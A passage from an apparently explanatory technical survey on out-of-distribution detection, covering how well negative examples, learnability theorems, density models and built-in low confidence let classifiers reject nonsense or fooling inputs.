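Sentences with half their words dropped made the best negatives. The model trained on them rejected an average of 87% of the other eight kinds of nonsense, compared with 75% for the model trained on shuffled sentences and 33% for the one trained on sorted copies. The remaining words are neither foreign nor out of order, so the model has to detect that the sentence is incomplete to reject it. Dhamija and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between letters and photographs as negatives for digits.

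Closeness to real text isn't enough, though. Human judges found the translation system's output the most comprehensible of the nine kinds, yet a model trained on it rejected only 21.3% of shuffled sentences. Phrases from that system are often locally fluent, so the model may have learned to detect something other than bad word order. The transfer results also leave out accuracy on ordinary sentences, so the dropped-word model may lead partly because it tends to reject sentences in general.

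A user may not want every scrambled sentence rejected. Someone who types "film boring terrible acting" is expressing an opinion that a sentiment classifier should recognise, even though the words don't form a sentence. OE's film-review classifier had a related problem with IMDB reviews.

### Where representative negatives come from

Of the three studies, Roy and colleagues' has the lowest detection figures and the most representative negatives. Its negatives and test outliers were both samples of the rare conditions that the same clinics see, so its AUROC of about 80% is a reasonable estimate of how well the detector would handle the next unfamiliar disease there. The estimate may even be too low, because in a real clinic some patients with rare conditions would have one of the 68 that the network trained on.

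Shah's negatives and test outliers have no such connection to what an orchard camera records. The nine kinds of scrambled text represent only the nine recipes used to make them. Text garbled by a faulty scanner or speech recogniser might resemble one of them, but the transfer results show that a classifier's ability to reject it would depend heavily on which one.

Hofmann and colleagues write that it is hard in practice to find training outliers that fully represent those a classifier meets in use. For text, they give C4, a large collection of ordinary writing, as a typical substitute. A clinic can collect more representative outliers because its patients keep presenting with unfamiliar diseases, and it can add each one to the negatives once it is diagnosed. Nobody selects these diseases to fool the classifier, so the next one will probably have something in common with the last few hundred.

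## Can a finite set of negatives cover the unrecognizable inputs?

Nonsense images have no source comparable to a clinic's supply of rare diseases, because nobody can draw a representative sample of everything that isn't a digit or a dog. Whether a finite set of negatives can "cover" such inputs depends on what the word means. It could mean any of these:

- Every possible input lies close to some negative.
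- The negatives teach the network a rule that also rejects inputs unlike any of them.
- No unrecognisable image gets high confidence, so even a deliberate search finds nothing.

### A negative near every input

Suppose each negative suppresses confident predictions on every image that differs from it by at most 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues used the same distance when they trained against worst-case noise. Each pixel can then vary over a range of at most 0.6, so in a 28-by-28 image, which has 784 pixels, one negative covers at most 0.6^784 of the space, or about 10^-174. Covering the whole space would therefore take more than 10^173 negatives.

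The last training set in the 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues contained 79,000 images, 60,000 of them digits. Even if all 79,000 had been negatives, they would have covered at most about one part in 10^169 of the input space.

The true requirement is higher still. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, images made only of pure black and pure white pixels. Any two of them differ by 1 in at least one pixel, so no negative can protect more than one, and these images alone require about 10^236 negatives.

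A larger distance doesn't rescue the idea. At 0.5, a single mid-grey image would be "close" to every possible picture, including every digit.

A network can reject an image without having seen anything close to it. Most of an MNIST picture is black, so a network could learn to reject any image whose average brightness is above 0.4. Uniform random static has an average brightness of about 0.5, and fewer than one static image in 10^20 falls below 0.4. This one rule would therefore reject almost all of the 10^1888 possible images, but it would still miss roughly 10^1866 of them, and a search could look for fooling images among those.

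### A rule that extends beyond the negatives

A finite training set is not an obstacle in itself, since networks also learn the known classes from finite sets. The 60,000 MNIST training digits cover only a small fraction of possible handwriting, yet networks trained on them misread only about 1% of new digits. But those new digits come from the same source as the training digits, while a nonsense image can come from anywhere, so rejecting it depends much more on how the network behaves far from its training examples.

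Suppose inputs are single numbers, the known ones lie between -1 and 1, and all the negatives are at 3. At least three rules fit these examples perfectly:

- Reject everything above 2.
- Reject everything more than 2 away from 0.
- Reject only numbers between 2.9 and 3.1.

The three rules give different answers at -50, and the examples give no reason to prefer one. Which rule a model learns depends on which functions it can represent and which of those training tends to find. A linear classifier can only learn a rule like the first. The hypersphere classifier that Ruff and colleagues tested favours the second, which may be why it did better with very few outliers. A flexible network can learn something like the third. This happened when Hendrycks and colleagues made negatives by adding noise and the classifier memorised the noise.

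The experiments also differ in how far the learned rule extended beyond the training negatives. Face detectors trained with scenery as negatives learned a rule that worked on new photographs, and a digit classifier trained with letters as negatives learned to reject Devanagari characters. The 2015 ImageNet network, trained with evolved images as negatives, learned to reject something close to "anything drawn by a CPPN", including pictures that people could recognise. A language model trained with sentences with missing words as negatives learned to reject most other kinds of scrambled text, but one trained with sorted copies learned very little. None of these sets of negatives came close to covering all possible inputs, so the number of negatives can't explain why some rules extended further than others.

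A rule also needs features that separate outliers from known images, and nothing in training makes a network learn features that its task doesn't require. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. A detector that used this network's features to measure how far dogs were from the known images had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the training task hadn't required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats.

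The paper also tested four larger networks trained on ImageNet. For each test set, it trained a linear classifier on the networks' features for both known images and outliers, which a developer normally couldn't do. Even this classifier couldn't cleanly separate the hardest outliers from the known images.

A distance-based detector improved by more than 10 points of AUROC on average when it used only the combinations of features most useful for a given set of outliers. But the combinations that worked best for unfamiliar ImageNet-like objects made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Negatives can help identify which features matter, but only for outliers that differ from the known images in ways similar to the negatives.

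### An extra class can't surround the known ones by itself

The final layer of an ordinary classifier limits the rules it can learn. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the extra class's lead over any other class is also a weighted sum plus a constant. Take two points, a and b, that the layer assigns to the extra class. At a point between them, a fraction t of the way from b to a, the lead is

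t × (lead at a) + (1 − t) × (lead at b)

Both leads are positive, so their weighted average is positive too. The extra class therefore also scores highest everywhere on the line between a and b. This makes its region convex, meaning it has no holes or dents. The same argument applies to each known class.

A linear softmax can't produce an extra class that surrounds the known ones, because that class's region would have a hole in the middle. In the one-dimensional example, suppose there are negatives at both -3 and 3, and the extra class's logit is higher than the known class's by 2 at -3 and by 4 at 3. At 0, where the known inputs are, it is then higher by 3, and the known class gets only 4.7% of the probability.

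Earlier layers can get around this by rearranging the inputs. Two ReLU units are enough, one computing max(x, 0) and the other max(−x, 0). Their sum is the distance from 0, so −3 and 3 both become 3. If the known class has a logit of 0 and the extra class has a logit of this sum minus 2, the network rejects every input more than 2 away from 0. The extra class's region is still convex in the space of the two features, but in the input space it lies on both sides of the known class.

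With negatives only at 3, a single threshold fits the data, so the network can fit them without this fold or the second unit. Enclosing a region in 784 dimensions takes at least 785 flat faces, so negatives that lie in only a few directions may leave the others open. That many well-placed faces could in principle enclose all the digits, but so loosely that most of the images inside would still be nonsense. Vernekar and colleagues' extra class enclosed two round clouds in a plane, where this is easy.

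Dhamija and colleagues make a related objection, that the extra class forces all outliers into one region of feature space. Earlier layers would have to map static, letters and sofas to that region while keeping digits out.

### What variety guarantees

Hendrycks and colleagues thought that training on sufficiently varied outliers would teach a network a general rule for detecting them. As evidence, they showed that using web pictures as outliers in training helped classifiers reject many other kinds of outlier, including noise. They didn't claim that every possible input had a negative example near it, or that a search could no longer find nonsense inputs that the classifier labels confidently.

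*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* gives this view some theoretical support. It derives an upper bound on a detector's error in use, which holds with a chosen probability. The bound is the sum of the training error, terms that depend on the network's complexity and the number of examples, and several other terms, including a "distribution shift error".

The shift term is the highest rate at which any rule that does as well as possible on the training data disagrees with the rule that is ideal in use. In the one-dimensional example, suppose half the test inputs are known, a quarter are outliers at 3 and a quarter are outliers at -3. If all the training negatives are at 3, the rule "reject everything above 2" is perfect in training but misses every outlier at -3, so the shift term is 25%.

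More negatives at 3 would leave it at 25%, as would negatives at 4, even though those add variety. Negatives at -3 would reduce it to 0.

The paper proves that adding new kinds of outlier can't increase the shift term, because fewer rules fit the larger training set. Under the paper's other assumptions, a more varied set therefore has an error bound that is lower or the same. The detector itself may not improve, since its actual error can lie anywhere below the bound and needn't fall when the bound does. The theorem also assumes that every training outlier really is an outlier, which was not true of Tiny Images.

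The paper's method, diverseMix, creates more variety by averaging pairs of outliers. The paper reports relative reductions in FPR95 of 24.4% on CIFAR-10 and 43.8% on CIFAR-100 compared with earlier methods. But an average always lies between the two original outliers, so the method can't produce examples far beyond the original set. An average can also land on a known class, as the average of -3 and 3 does in the example, though averaging two unrelated photographs will rarely produce a clean picture of a known class.

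*Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023), which introduced DivOE, says that earlier work assumes the collected outliers cover the boundary around the known data. It calls finding such outliers in advance impractical or even infeasible.

### Learning to reject without any negatives

Other theorists ask what a detector can learn from known examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study this question in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper, "Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?". They consider a family of possible situations, each with one source of known inputs and one of outliers. The algorithm trains on labelled examples from the known source only and is tested on a mix of inputs from both.

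Under this definition, detection is learnable if a single algorithm approaches the lowest error its set of rules allows as the number of examples grows. It must do so at a rate that holds for every situation in the family.

Their main results on error are:

- If the family contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable. The only requirement is that the available rules include at least two different ways of dividing inputs into known and outlier. The proof relies on situations where the same input can come from either source.
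- Detection can remain unlearnable even if known inputs and outliers never overlap. This holds when every input is an outlier under at least one available rule, there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept as known, and the rules have finite VC dimension. VC dimension measures how flexible a set of rules is, and a finite value is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable.
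- For fully connected ReLU networks in the no-overlap case, some network size makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This assumes that confusing two known classes costs no more than calling a known input an outlier.

Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC, and conclude that one shouldn't expect a detection algorithm that works universally.

The last result describes what happens with unlimited data and a large enough network, so it doesn't show that 60,000 images of digits are enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, and in a finite space an algorithm can succeed simply by accepting the images it has already seen and rejecting all others. But if the known images could be any half of the 10^1888 possible ones, the algorithm would need a list of about that length.

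*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability. Detection is "uniformly" learnable if one can fix in advance how many examples are needed for a given accuracy, whatever the situation. It is "non-uniformly" learnable if the algorithm always stops eventually but may need more examples in some situations than in others. In the table of results, "bounded" means that the known inputs fit inside a region whose size is given in advance.

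| Assumption about known inputs and outliers | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Separated by more than a given distance | Yes | Yes if bounded, otherwise not always |
| No overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly | Yes | Yes if bounded, otherwise not always |
| No overlap, and the known inputs form a convex region | No in two or more dimensions | No in two or more dimensions |
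| No overlap, convex region, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | No, even if bounded |

The case in the second row has a simple algorithm. If every outlier is more than a distance τ from every known input, a ball of radius τ around a known example contains no outliers. The algorithm accepts anything inside such a ball and rejects everything else. It has to cover only the known images, a much smaller set than the nonsense inputs, but it requires knowing τ. In the worst case, the number of balls also grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

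Without that gap, algorithms may be able to do little. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a share α of test inputs are outliers, then for every algorithm there is some situation with no overlap where its expected error is at least α(1 − α). If one input in ten is an outlier, this minimum is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input.

They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever some available rule is perfect and the set of rules is simple enough for ordinary classification. Their counterexample uses rules that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. The algorithm sees only accepted numbers, and however many it sees, infinitely many candidates for the exception remain.

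A single negative would solve this problem by revealing the exception. The theorems therefore don't prove that training on negatives must fail, and both papers explicitly exclude such training. But if there were a hundred exceptions and the negatives revealed sixty, the other forty would be as hard to find as before unless some pattern connected them to the sixty. Training on a finite set of negatives relies on such a pattern, and the theorems don't establish whether images have one.

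### Leaving nothing for a search to find

Average detection scores are very weak evidence of whether fooling images remain. Suppose a tester tries 10,000 random static images and the classifier gives none of them a confident answer. The tester can then be 95% sure that fewer than about 0.03% of all static images would get one. For 28-by-28 images, up to about 3 × 10^1884 exceptions could still exist. AUROC would be almost perfect with or without these exceptions, even though someone searching for a fooling image needs to find only one.

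Even a billion more images of the same kind would reduce the possible number of exceptions only to about 3 × 10^1879. Ruling out exceptions entirely requires a proof that covers whole regions of images at once, as Bitterwolf and colleagues gave for small balls around outliers.

The goal also has to include accuracy on the known classes. A ten-class network that gave every input equal probabilities would have no fooling images but would be useless. Meeting both goals is difficult because a digit can turn into nonsense gradually. If someone blends a 3 into static, the classifier's confidence has to fall before the digit becomes unreadable, and people won't agree on exactly when that is. A network whose confidence falls early will reject some readable digits, as Roos's networks did.

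Adding each round's fooling images to the negatives tests this kind of coverage. On MNIST, Nguyen and colleagues still found confidently classified nonsense after fourteen rounds of retraining. A longer loop or a different network might still succeed, but the number of fooling images already removed gave no indication of how many were left.

### Changing the features

Dhamija and colleagues treat the set of classes to reject as infinite. A simple rule can identify every member of an infinite set, as "the last digit is even" does for even numbers, but nobody knows a similarly simple property that all unknown images share.

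One proposed method trains the network to give negatives short feature vectors. The suggested benefit is that the network might spend its capacity on the known classes instead of learning specific features for unknown ones.

With this method, the outliers can lie near the centre of feature space with the known classes around them, so they don't all have to be collected in one outer region. But the network learns to give outliers short feature vectors from a finite set of negatives, and the method works on a new nonsense image only if the network does the same for that image. It worked on Devanagari characters, but in van den Bergh and colleagues' tests, shorter feature vectors were a disadvantage when the negatives resembled a known class.

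### Modelling the pictures themselves

Nguyen and colleagues proposed using a generative model instead. An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. A generative model of the joint distribution, p(y, x), would also provide p(x), the probability of the image itself. If p(x) were very low, the system could discount even a confident label. In principle, this needs no negatives, because the model learns what real images are like. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't test the idea on ImageNet because the generative models of the time didn't scale to such large images.

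Later density models could be trained on photographs, but they sometimes assigned higher likelihood to outliers than to their training data. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs did this with images of house numbers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* cites several other papers that found the same problem.

One explanation is that the most probable image can look nothing like a typical one. Suppose "images" consist of 784 independent values, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at a point is proportional to exp(−length²/2), so it is highest at the blank image, where every value is 0. A typical sample has a squared length of about 784, so its density is about e^392, or 10^170, times lower. A detector that rejected only low-density images would accept the blank image at any threshold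 that let real samples through.

Others doubt that this is what goes wrong in practice. According to Fang and colleagues, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) consider it implausible that relevant outliers lie where the true density is high, and argue that very small errors in estimating the density are enough to make detection fail. Their explanation fits the theoretical equivalence between density models and classifiers trained against uniform noise, under which the ideal model rejects images of house numbers even though the trained one fails to.

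If estimation errors are the cause, a better generative model should help, and the original proposal remains open. But a deliberate search could still exploit the remaining errors by looking for images that get both a high p(x) and a confident label, so replacing the classifier with a density model doesn't by itself remove the need for a worst-case test.

### Building in low confidence

Hein, Meinke and their colleagues argue that low confidence has to come from the network's design or from a proof. Ordinary ReLU networks become confident far from the data whatever finite set of negatives they train on, unless the extra class happens to score highest there. A formula that lowers confidence with distance from the data prevents this in every direction, including those where nobody has collected negatives.

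Such a formula covers distant inputs without listing them, but it doesn't cover inputs that resemble the known images. For those, these methods still train on negatives, and their provable bounds are much weaker. A guarantee can therefore replace some negatives, mostly those with so little in common with the known classes that distance alone is enough to reject them.
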